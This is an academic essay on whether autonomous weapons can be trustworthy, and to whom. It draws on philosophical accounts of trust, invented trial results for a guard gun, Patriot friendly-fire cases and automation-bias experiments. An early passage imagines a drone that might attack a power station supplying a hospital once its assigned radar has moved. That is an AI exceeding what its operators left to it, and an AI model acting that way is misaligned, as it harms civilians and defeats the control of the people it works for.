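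The gunner's reliance has limits, because a heat-seeking missile may perform well in an empty desert and badly in a burning town. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use such weapons, but does not justify rejecting them altogether. This seems correct for the missile, since an army can keep it out of burning towns and use it elsewhere.

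The hard case is a weapon that replans its own mission. Suppose a platoon has to cross a valley at dawn and sends a drone ahead to destroy an enemy radar. The drone finds that the radar has moved out of reach. It can search the next valley, return, or attack the power station that supplies both the radar and a hospital. A human scout would probably know that the platoon wanted a safe crossing but would not want to cut off a hospital's power to get it. The drone's designers may have programmed it only to stop the radar from working.

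Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it. Even if he meant well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the decoration. Normal people, she says, pick up the cues that mark such limits. So even a drone that somehow wished the platoon well could be a bad choice for this mission if it did not understand what the platoon had and had not left to it.

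By sending the drone, the platoon has done what Baier thinks people do when they trust. It has left something it values, its safety, in the drone's care and given the drone some discretion over how to protect it. But if Ryan is right, nothing in the drone can respond to that as a trusted person would. The problem is practical as well as verbal, because the soldiers have taken on the risks of trusting the drone when they have grounds only for relying on it.

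Armies can reduce the drone's discretion. They can limit it to one kind of target, in one valley, for one hour, and make it return if the radar is gone. This makes it something like a guided missile again, and test results become useful again, but the army loses much of the discretion it bought the drone for. An army could allow more freedom over an empty stretch of sea, where the drone is less likely to hit a hospital by mistake.

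Alternatively, the platoon can bring a handler who knows how the drone tends to change its plans. The comparison with dogs is encouraging up to a point, since handlers work well with animals whose minds they do not share. But a dog behaves much the same from one week to the next. If the army updates the drone's model overnight, a handler who spent the spring learning its behavior may know rather little about the version that flies the next morning.

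## Whether trustworthiness belongs to the system or to a relationship

When a drone gets a new model, its handler might ask whether the drone itself is trustworthy, much as she might ask whether its battery is full. She might also ask whether she has good reason to rely on it, given her training and her stake in the mission. Assessors who fill in the checklists mostly address the first question and record trustworthiness as something a system has more or less of. This is harder to defend for weapons than for most machines, because the people around a weapon want opposite things from it.

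### Obligations that come from functions

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, by the philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023), makes the best case for trustworthiness as a property of the system. It begins by criticising lists of what makes AI trustworthy. If one list includes explainability and another prefers transparency, neither list shows which is right. Nor can anyone tell whether a list will work for a system unlike those its writers had in mind, such as a target recogniser. Simion and Kelp looked for the single property that determines what belongs on the list for each kind of machine.

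On this account, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations. The more strongly a babysitter is disposed to do what babysitters ought to do, the more trustworthy she is. Calling someone simply "trustworthy" means that they come close enough to the maximum, and how close is enough depends on the conversation. The conversation also affects which obligations count. When Ann's patients call her a trustworthy physician, they may have different duties in mind than people with a stake in the hospital do.

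Machines don't make promises, but they have functions, and they can fail to meet the standards those functions set, just as a heart malfunctions when it beats at the wrong rate. Simion and Kelp distinguish two sources of functions. A design function is what the designers meant a thing to do, even if it never succeeds in doing it. An etiological function is something useful that earlier things of the same kind did, which helps explain why such things still exist. Cutting is a kitchen knife's function in both senses.

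The two sources can conflict. Suppose a developer builds a cancer-diagnosis program that cannot recognise the simplest tumours, and its design never required it to. The program works exactly as designed but is clearly less trustworthy than a normal one. Simion and Kelp explain that such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one falls short of a standard for its kind. When the two sources conflict, the historical function takes priority because it is tied to actually doing the job.

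The account also explains why lists should differ. A credit-scoring program should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their chances. A diagnostic program may be trustworthy even if it gives patients no explanation, since few of them could follow one.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) offers an engineering version of this view. It describes trustworthiness as a system's capability to uphold predefined commitments, which it calls contracts, on matters such as predictive performance, fairness and technical reliability. Designers typically write these contracts and enforce them whenever they retrain the system. That could help the handler, who would know which of her drone's abilities last night's update had to preserve. But the people under the drone's flight path usually have no say in what the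 contracts contain.

### What follows for a weapon

On this account, an ordinary guided missile can be highly trustworthy. Its designers meant it to destroy vehicles and kill their crews, and armies keep buying such missiles because earlier ones did so. If it hits what the gunner aims at nearly every time, it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, regardless of who was in the vehicle or who started the war.

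Some items on the checklist still apply to weapons. Crew safety is one, because a missile that explodes on its launcher fails in its function. Sparing civilians is less certain. It belongs on the list only if it helps to explain why armies keep the weapon. That is plausible for a precision bomb that a government buys because civilian deaths reduce its support, but a rocket whose buyers want to terrorise towns does not meet the condition. Simion and Kelp say that AI systems should be safe, just and beneficent insofar as this is part of functioning properly, which implies that such a rocket could be fully trustworthy.

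If history takes priority over design in determining what a gun is for, a gun designed to be cautious can count as defective. Suppose engineers build a gun that holds its fire whenever the target is uncertain, and it therefore stops fewer intruders than older guns. If guns of this kind exist because they stop intruders, the cautious gun is like a knife made blunt on purpose. One could reply that it belongs to a new kind with no history yet, or that restraint was among the benefits that kept the older guns in use. Both replies are sensible, but somebody has to choose which kind or benefit counts, and a soldier might choose differently from a shepherd who lives near the gun.

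### The critics

Rune Nyrup objected in 2023 that knives are a misleading example, because the person who has to trust a knife is usually its user, and a good knife serves its user. Many other machines work as intended while acting against the interests of the people who would trust them. Companies build recommender systems to keep people watching, and they keep using the ones that succeed, even when those systems foster addiction or draw viewers towards extreme material. Nyrup grants that a sword can be a trusty tool for terrible acts, but suspects that policymakers use "trustworthy" in a moral sense, for systems that it would be good for people to trust. Weapons fit this objection even better than recommenders do, since viewers get some benefit from a recommender and a weapon's targets get none from the weapon.

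J. Adam Carter asked which of a system's functions create the obligations relevant to trustworthiness. A tumour detector's function is to represent the world correctly, whereas a video recommender's is to bring something about. If only functions of representing create these obligations, a program that writes excellent code cannot be trustworthy. If all functions do, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even if it spreads conspiracy theories. The same problem arises for weapons that combine both kinds of function. A target recogniser represents the world and a missile changes it, so on the narrow reading an army could call the recogniser trustworthy but not the missile it guides. On the broad reading both could qualify. On either reading, what happens to the people in a targeted vehicle has no bearing on whether the system is trustworthy.

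Choi raises a more basic doubt in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, denying that functions create obligations by themselves. Suppose a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles all her life, and she has survived because she is good at it. Her maker intended her to navigate, and doing it well has kept her alive, yet she has no obligation to navigate. It is hard to see why a satnav should have one. Choi considers several explanations. Perhaps the satnav has a positive attitude towards navigating well, but that would make navigating rational for it, not obligatory. Perhaps it must preserve itself, like the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, but then one has to explain why it ought to exist. The same doubt applies to killing, since a person whom an army had bred to fight, and kept alive for fighting well, would have no obligation to kill.

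In a paper answering their critics, Kelp and Simion argue that functions require less than Choi supposes. A satnav that nobody installs does not violate an obligation, because a function only settles what a thing should do when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarifies what a function requires, but not why the requirement is an obligation. A kettle should also boil water in normal conditions, but a broken kettle has not neglected a duty.

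Choi also distinguishes duties owed to somebody from duties owed to nobody in particular, and this distinction matters more for weapons. If Alice owes Bob a duty and ignores it for no reason, Bob can feel betrayed. But rich people may have an obligation to give money away even if no poor person has a right to it. The standard set by a missile's function looks at most like the second kind of duty, since it is owed neither to the gunner nor to the people in the vehicle.

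Choi also asks about machines that do more than their function requires. Two guns might stop intruders equally well, but one has a motor that happens to squeal two seconds before the gun fires. Nobody designed the squeal and armies don't buy the gun for it, but it gives shepherds time to drop to the ground, so they have good reason to count on it. Kelp and Simion discuss a similar puzzle about two nurseries with the same record. They think handing out stickers doesn't make a nursery more trustworthy, but serving more fruit may, because moral and social norms require nurseries to feed children well. They cannot say the same about the gun's squeal, because they do not think artefacts are subject to moral norms. They would have to call the squeal merely reliable, which is consistent but probably wouldn't satisfy the shepherds who depend on it.

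### Obligations borrowed from soldiering

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness means meeting obligations, but derives them from the role an AI system takes on. The system usually takes over part of a human role in an existing practice, such as medical diagnosis. Its obligations come from the norms that should govern that part once everybody has adjusted to the machine. A diagnostic program need not explain itself while doctors understand their patients' cases well enough to provide the explanations. If doctors come to rely on it so much that they lose this understanding, the program then has an obligation to explain itself.

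Soldiering has plenty of norms, so this proposal requires much more of a weapon. A good sentry challenges strangers before firing, accepts a surrender and calls for help when he has wounded somebody. A gun that replaces him inherits these duties unless the army gives them to someone else, such as a soldier who watches a monitor and can call a medic. If the army later removes that soldier, those duties pass to the gun, which becomes less trustworthy even though the gun itself hasn't changed. A sentry should also refuse an order to shoot villagers who are fetching water. A gun cannot refuse, and the only obvious way to compensate is to keep a person in a position to refuse.

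It is less clear which norms *should* govern soldiering. As a first approximation, Nyrup chooses those that best allow a practice to achieve its overall social function. If the function of soldiering is to win wars, the norms will require mercy only when mercy helps to win. Nyrup saw that many practices serve unjust ends and suggested defining a practice in moral terms, as learned behaviour that lets people coordinate in ways that benefit everyone or hold one another appropriately accountable. War does not benefit everyone, but an army with working military courts might still qualify by holding soldiers accountable. An army that massacres people with impunity would not be engaged in a practice, so its guns would have no obligations to break, although they are the ones most people would want to call untrustworthy. Kelp and Simion raise the same problem about YouTube.

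Kelp and Simion also object that Nyrup's view applies moral norms too widely. They find it implausible that machines become subject to moral norms by replacing people in factories. The example supports them less than it seems to, because safety engineers hold robot arms to much the same rule as human workers, who shouldn't swing heavy metal parts near their colleagues' heads. Nyrup can accept that this rule applies to robot arms without supposing that they have a conscience.

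### The reply about the gang member

Kelp and Simion answer Carter and Nyrup's main objection by saying that their own account is primarily about trustworthiness to do a given thing. On this account, YouTube's recommender is trustworthy to keep people watching, but not to prevent conspiracy theories or do the morally right thing, because neither is one of its functions. They think both verdicts are correct, so they accept the broader side of Carter's dilemma.

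A critic may still ask whether the recommender is trustworthy without qualification. Kelp and Simion distinguish "George is trustworthy" from "George is a trustworthy babysitter", and say that the second kind of phrase, which names a domain, is the natural one for extending their account. Someone can be trustworthy in a domain even if its purpose is bad. If the head of a gang orders a killing, a member's readiness to carry it out swiftly counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member, even though the killing is abhorrent. The same applies to AI. Moral norms still govern what people do with a system, and the recommender's bad effects are a reason to modify it, use it with caution or perhaps not use it at all, but in their view these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

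This meets part of the objection. People often call something trustworthy without approving of it. A gang boss, for example, surely knows which of his men he can count on. A general can likewise truthfully call a missile trustworthy in the sense that it hits what the gunner selects. It also makes sense to decide separately whether to use the missile, so that a good test result does not settle that question.

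With this reply, however, they can't fully keep their 2023 promise to explain why justice and safety are on the lists. If moral norms have no bearing on trustworthiness, justice belongs on a list only when a machine's function requires it. The European experts meant something stronger, since they defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The label "trustworthy AI" also doesn't name a job, as "babysitter" does, so on this account a reader who sees it on a weapon has to ask what the weapon can be trusted to do.

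The gang example also omits the person to whom the gang member is trustworthy. He is trustworthy to his boss, but a victim who knows he is punctual has good reason to flee. Readers assume the boss is meant because a gang member's obligations are to his gang. Simion and Kelp come close to this point when they let Ann's patients and the hospital's stakeholders pick out different duties. But a machine's functions determine its obligations, and each speaker can only choose among those. The people in the vehicle have none to choose from, because none of the missile's functions is to keep them alive.

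Karen Jones made a similar complaint about some accounts of trustworthy people in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. If being trustworthy only means having motives strong enough to get a job done, "the truster drops out of the picture" and only a relation between a person and a deed remains. Jones defines a person as trustworthy with respect to another in a certain domain if she is competent there and would treat the other's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A gun may never treat anything as a reason, so it fails this definition for much the same reasons that lead Ryan to say machines can only be relied on. But her definition includes the truster, and an account of weapons needs to do the same.

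### Evidence, reliability and interests

People who say that trustworthiness is relative may mean that the evidence for it varies with the observer, that reliability varies with the task and the user, or that what deserves trust depends on whose interests are at stake. Someone who holds that trustworthiness is a property of the system can accept the points about evidence and reliability fairly easily.

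A test engineer may have watched a gun make a thousand decisions while the shepherds outside have heard only rumours, but both are forming opinions about the same gun. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence against him. People who see only that evidence ought not to trust him, although he would not let them down. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill concludes that anyone who wants trust has to be trustworthy and give others usable evidence of it. Her example is a shop that makes itself vulnerable to its customers by taking back socks without asking questions. An army could do something similar by promising to compensate every civilian its gun hits, whoever was at fault. Shepherds who could not understand a test report would understand that promise, and it would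 be expensive if the gun were bad.

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that even a rifle's tendency to jam can't be rated on a single scale from 0 to 1, because it depends on where the rifle is used and who uses it. The same rifle may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A marine who regularly clears out the sand will have less trouble than a novice. Some specialised weapons are less reliable than others on average but more reliable in the one environment they were built for. The performance of an autonomous weapon depends on more people, since one working robotic rifleman may need a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist. Wood therefore wants armies to ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates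 it.

One of Wood's examples is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. It generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so if soldiers fire it where there are both, it may well destroy the transmitter. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the users for firing it in the wrong place. He is right that the missile has not gone rogue, but that does not make the people at the transmitter any safer.

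Wood also argues that reliability depends on the user because predictability does. A dog's owner, for example, can predict behavior that would surprise a stranger. Wood conflates what a user does to a weapon with what a user knows about it. Cleaning a rifle changes how often it jams, but a missile will fly to the same transmitter whether or not anyone predicted it. Neither kind of dependence refutes the view that trustworthiness belongs to the system. Chemists treat solubility as a property of sugar even though sugar dissolves in water and not in oil.

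If trustworthiness belongs to the system alone, it is hard to explain why people with different interests have different reasons to trust the same system. Suppose the soldiers behind a gun and the fighters attacking it have read the same test reports and agree about the weather and the crew's skill. The soldiers have good reason to count on the gun to stop an attack. The fighters have none, and more information would not change that. This difference can still be a matter of fact. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs at doses that are harmless to people, and a vet can establish both facts, but how poisonous it is depends on who eats it. Trustworthiness seems to work the same way. A gun's dispositions belong to the gun, but whether they make it worthy of trust also depends on who is trusting it.

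Some philosophers go further and treat trust as a moral relationship. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes trust as accepted vulnerability and warns, as Ryan does, that talk of trustworthy machines hides human responsibility. It recommends speaking of trust in relationships that AI mediates, with attention to who has power over whom. That advice is useful for a gun, but the definition fits the shepherds poorly because nobody asked them to accept their vulnerability. The paper also acknowledges that engineers rarely get such ideas in a form they can use.

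*'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'* (2022) argues that whenever one person trusts another to do something, the social relationship behind that trust determines whether motives matter. Most people want a friend to visit them in hospital out of affection, but they are content for a plumber to fix the tap for money. Soldiers who regard a gun as equipment can therefore rely on it without considering motives. Shepherds have no such working relationship with the gun and rely on it only because they have to walk past it.

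### A guard gun on a fence

These points can be combined into one statement with four variables: system S is trustworthy to person P for task T in conditions C. Roughly, this is true if P, knowing all the relevant facts, would have good reason to leave to S whatever P has at stake in the task. P is assumed to know these facts so that trustworthiness doesn't depend on what evidence P happens to have. The conditions include the weather, the crew, the enemy's tricks and the software version. P can be a criminal, so S being trustworthy to P does not settle whether anybody ought to use S, which Kelp and Simion rightly treat as a separate question.

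O'Neill is the best guide to how trust depends on the task. If somebody asked whether you trust fishmongers or primary school teachers, she says, a sensible response would be "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she says one might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack. In her view, people should judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. She thinks simply aiming for more trust is stupid, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much.

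Engineers can test a gun's competence and reliability, while honesty applies to the company and the army that report the results. But using O'Neill's tests also requires specifying who is doing the trusting. A competent, honest and reliable bailiff will take a debtor's television when he said he would. The creditor can trust him to collect the debt, but the debtor can at most trust him to leave whatever the law protects.

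Imagine an automatic gun on the fence of a small base in sheep country. At night it fires without further orders at anyone nearby whom it classes as an armed attacker. It is supposed to hold its fire for civilians, fighters who surrender, and soldiers, who wear radio tags. Engineers unload it and stage 1,000 approaches on clear nights. Then they update the software so that the gun needs less evidence before firing, and repeat the trial. The table gives invented results.

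| Who approaches | What the gun should do | Approaches | Right before update | Right after update |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soldiers with tags | Hold fire | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Armed attackers | Fire | 250 | 230 | 246 |
| Unarmed civilians | Hold fire | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Shepherds with rifles | Hold fire | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Fighters surrendering | Hold fire | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone | | 1,000 | 952 | 957 |

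The soldiers asleep inside the fence have good reason to trust the gun to stop attackers, and more reason after the update, which raised the share of attackers it catches from 92% to about 98%. A shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves has no reason to trust the same gun, running the same software on the same night, not to shoot him. The update raised the chance that it would fire at him from six in ten to eight in ten.

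How good a system has to be depends on what a person stands to lose and how often they have to take the risk. Suppose a woman walks home past the fence every night and, in line with the figure for unarmed civilians, the gun has a 3% chance of firing at her each time, independently of the other nights. The chance that it fires at her at least once in 30 nights is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. She would be foolish to rely on the gun, even though a soldier might be glad of one that is right 97% of the time.

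The answer can also change for one person within a minute. A fighter attacking the base has no reason to trust the gun with his life. If he drops his rifle and raises his hands, he needs it to recognise his surrender, which it does in 80% of cases before the update and 60% after. Fog affects people unequally, because the radio tags still protect the soldiers while the cameras detect less of everyone else.

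A defender of the property view may object that on this scheme every effective weapon is untrustworthy to somebody. That is true, but it is not always a criticism of the weapon. The gun would be a poor one if attackers could count on it to let them through. Whether a person has a complaint depends on whether they were liable to attack, and the shepherd was not. Walzer would say that the attacker was liable whichever side was in the wrong, and McMahan that he was liable only if his own side was. Filling in the four blanks shows who can reasonably count on the gun, but it does not settle that disagreement.

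### What one score leaves out

A procurement office that wanted a single number could divide the gun's correct decisions by the total number of approaches. The gun would score 95.2% before the update and 95.7% after it, so the office would probably buy the update. But the updated gun fires at 32 of the 40 shepherds instead of 24, and at four of the ten surrendering fighters instead of two.

Much of the score comes from the tagged soldiers, who are the easiest people to recognise. If the office counted only the 150 others whom the gun ought to spare, the update would reduce correct decisions from 122 to 111, or from about 81% to 74%. Both calculations are correct, but the update looks like an improvement only when the tagged soldiers are counted.

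The office could instead give different weights to different mistakes. If it counted firing at the wrong person as twice as bad as missing an attacker, the old version would get 76 penalty points and the new one 82, so the update would count as making the gun worse. With equal weights, the totals would be 48 and 43, and the update would count as an improvement. Choosing the weights means taking a position on how soldiers and civilians should share danger, the question on which Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Margalit and Walzer. The office can defend its choice in public if it publishes the weights and the separate results, but outsiders cannot tell that it made a choice if it publishes only the total.

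O'Neill makes a similar complaint about opinion polls, which ask people whether they trust a whole profession when they actually trust some professionals in some matters. People have to average these careful judgements into one answer. She also criticises the performance indicators that British governments used for schools, hospitals and the police, because officials chose them for ease of measurement and control. If one examination board set easier papers, schools had a reason to choose it even when the course was worse. A supplier whose contract depends on the gun's total score has a similar incentive. Adding another 1,000 approaches by tagged soldiers to the trial would raise the updated gun's score to almost 98%, but the gun would still fire at four out of five shepherds with rifles.

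## Who has reason to trust a weapon: commanders, crews, civilians, enemies and suppliers

People who fear a gun on a fence can walk another way, but they have less choice with a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and dives on a target. In a hypothetical example, a crew launches one from a truck. It circles over a valley for up to an hour, looks for armed vehicles and the fighters around them, and sends the crew a picture of each possible target. It dives when a crew member approves. If jamming cuts the radio link, it no longer needs approval to attack anything that scores above a threshold the commander set before launch.

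| Party | What they need from it | Evidence they can get | What they can do if it fails them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | It attacks only what the order covers, within the set area and time | Test reports, legal review, records of earlier missions | Raise the threshold or withdraw it; answer for the strike |
| Crew | Correct proposals, a clear sign of doubt, a working abort command | Training and their own flights | Refuse to approve; report the fault |
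| Soldiers nearby | It recognises them as friendly | Briefings, stories from other units | Take cover; radio the crew |
| Civilians in the valley | It leaves them alone, even near a target | What neighbours have seen | Flee; ask for payment afterwards |
| Enemy fighters | It spares them if they surrender or are badly wounded | Leaflets, broadcasts, the fate of comrades | Almost nothing at the time |
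| Supplier | The buyer keeps to the agreed uses | The contract, and little sight of actual use | Stop supplying; go to court |
| State that buys it | It works when needed, and the supplier keeps delivering | Its own tests, inspections, the contract | Change supplier; change the law |

The munition can kill civilians and enemy fighters, but they learn about it mostly from what has happened to other people. The commander and crew have far better evidence but do not always use it well.

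### Commanders and crews

Crew members over-rely on a machine when they act on its output more readily than its performance in that situation justifies, and under-rely on it when they act less readily than that. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely automation bias. It leads people to do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. They call the tendency to under-rely algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine performs better.

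The best-known military case of over-reliance is the Patriot, the air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

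A day later, an American F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. He had no way to check whether the battery would fire on him, and after the Tornado was shot down he had some reason to fear that it would.

On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre explains that the unit had by then put its launchers on standby to prevent a repetition. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer had meant to keep the decision to fire and did not know that the order would make the battery fire.

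John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the accidents for the US Army, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, including these two accidents. A system that had passed its tests could still have this 18% failure rate because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired few missiles, so the batteries had far more chances to mistake a friend for an enemy than to meet an enemy. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board recommended more involvement and control by operators, which helps only if they have time to look at something other than the display that is misleading them.

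People can also trust a machine too little. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's own inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code while crew members reported a descending one with a military code. On either account, the people on Flight 655 would have been safer if the crew had relied more on the machine.

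### Experiments on reliance

Accidents cannot show how common either error is, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that go well. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the international security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both errors. The participants lived in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and cities in China and Russia.

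Each respondent had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They gave a first answer and then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI system that had either undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The researchers randomized the type of adviser, its level of testing and whether the advice was correct, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, respondents received no advice.

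People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it wrongly, and the bias levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the overconfidence of beginners. The result for the most experienced group is somewhat uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Respondents were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested.

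None of this showed how soldiers would behave. In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to 236 cadets there. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The estimates are about 18% for the comparison group and 8% for the cadets when only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted and the results are adjusted for differences between the groups.

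The cadets probably did over-rely less, but it is harder to say why. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than chance. The gap in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's teaching about AI helped, but in the same analysis a respondent's background in AI made no detectable difference. General military training, or taking an aircraft recognition task more seriously, might also explain the result.

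Their figures for under-reliance are doubtful. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training does not cure aversion. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 702 people had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes around 1,580 trials, and the paper counts 1,592. The cadets' numbers match in the same way. The count therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, including many in which the respondent was already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If so, the 45% rejection rate is not a measure of distrust.

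The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was human or artificial made little difference. For the matched members of the public, neither description mattered much. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in ordinary service. In the experiment, however, the label was uninformative, because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other. When a crew adjusts its reliance to what the supplier and testers say, its safety depends on whether those statements are accurate.

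The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did, but they also worried more about its dangers. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. A 2023 survey of Americans by Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that people's willingness to use AI technologies exceeded their trust in them, which the researchers called a trust paradox. Paul Lushenko, who has surveyed American cadets and officers, found in 2025 that officers' trust depended on a combination of what a system was for, how well they expected it to work and who supervised it. These studies record answers to questionnaires, and even the aircraft task, which recorded decisions, involved no fatigue or incoming fire.

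The main danger for the munition's crew may come after a long run of success. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has approved 200 correct proposals will check the next one less carefully. The commander could mix in test pictures with known answers, as airport security does with fake images of weapons, and tell crew members how often they caught the false ones.

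The crew is not always at fault. If a commander orders it to approve everything above a score of 70, its members may see that 70 is too low. Kahn and colleagues point out that this is an organisational failure rather than operator bias. They think the early reports about Israel's Lavender program, which described officers spending seconds on each target, were probably misleading, and that its use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. The distinction matters little to the family in a targeted house, but it determines whom to retrain and whom to hold responsible.

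### Civilians

The people in the valley did not choose the munition and will not see its test results. They may have opinions about such weapons. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But polls reach few people who live where such weapons are used, and someone who opposes a weapon can still have to rely on it.

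A farmer may drive a pickup that looks a little like the ones that carry machine guns. If the munition mistakes it for a target once in every 1,000 flights, and flies 200 times in a season, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. To keep his risk over the season at 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Showing this by testing alone, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about 60,000 test flights past a pickup like his without a mistake. Simulations make that number feasible, but his safety then also depends on whether the simulated pickup resembles his.

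Even if the munition did better in tests, the farmer would still be at risk, because it could recognise him correctly and kill him anyway. Proportionality may permit a commander to attack a rocket launcher while the farmer is driving past it. So he could have reason to trust the munition not to target him, but still not trust it to leave him alive. When an army tells civilians its weapons are accurate, it usually means the weapons won't target them, but civilians care more about whether they will survive.

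Limiting the munition to military objects such as tanks, as the Red Cross proposes for autonomous weapons, would help. The farmer could then stay away from those objects and would no longer need 60,000 test flights. The army could also make promises that villagers can check. For example, it could publicly promise not to attack within 500 metres of the clinic or the Thursday market. If it kept that promise for months, the villagers would have evidence that does not depend on reading a test report or believing a spokesman. Testing by a neutral state or organisation and a record of paying families after mistakes would add to that evidence.

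Civilians can have reason to trust a weapon that a hostile army flies over their homes, even if they think badly of the army. A farmer can believe that the war is a crime, wish the weapon would crash, and still have good reason to drive to the clinic because nothing has ever attacked the road. Without arrangements to protect the road from attack, he has no good reason to count on the weapon, however well it performs for the crew.

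### Enemy fighters

An enemy fighter in the valley has even less reason to welcome the munition, since its purpose is to kill him. But Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. The fighter could show this intention by dropping his rifle and raising his hands, but if he expects to be killed anyway, he has little reason to stop shooting.

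People have surrendered to drones. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed reconnaissance drone from the battleship *Wisconsin*, knowing that it was spotting for the ship's guns. In late 2022 the Ukrainian army released a video explaining how Russian soldiers could surrender to a drone. Near Bakhmut, in May 2023, a Russian soldier signalled to the drone above his trench that he wanted to live. The operators dropped a note with instructions to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. In each case a person was watching the video feed. When jamming cuts the link to the munition over the valley, no operator can see the man surrender, so whether he lives depends on what the engineers built the software to recognise.

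Aircraft crews have also refused surrenders. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two insurgents were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. Article 41 contains no exception for aircraft. Some lawyers argue that a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it, and a munition cannot take prisoners. But under the Protocol, a patrol that is too small to bring its prisoners back must release them, and a munition could do the equivalent by flying on.

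Article 37's ban on perfidy protects the confidence on which surrender depends. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone in this way, for example by waving a white flag and then opening fire. An army has no general duty to be honest with the enemy, and may lawfully hide its munitions, use decoys and broadcast false information about its plans.

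An army plans perfidy if it broadcasts that its drones will spare anyone who raises both arms but intends to kill those who do. If the software merely fails to recognise the gesture, the army has no intent to betray, and Article 37 does not apply. In an intermediate case, the army makes the same broadcast although its own tests show that the software misses four surrenders in ten. It may hope the software will work, but it has invited people to risk their lives on a claim it knows is unreliable, and it is at least breaking the separate duty to take precautions.

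Kant gave a reason for such rules that does not depend on any treaty. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that a state at war must not commit acts that would make mutual confidence impossible in a future peace, such as assassination, poisoning, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason. He argued that each side must keep some trust in the enemy's way of thinking even during war, because otherwise they could never conclude a peace and the fighting would turn into a war of extermination.

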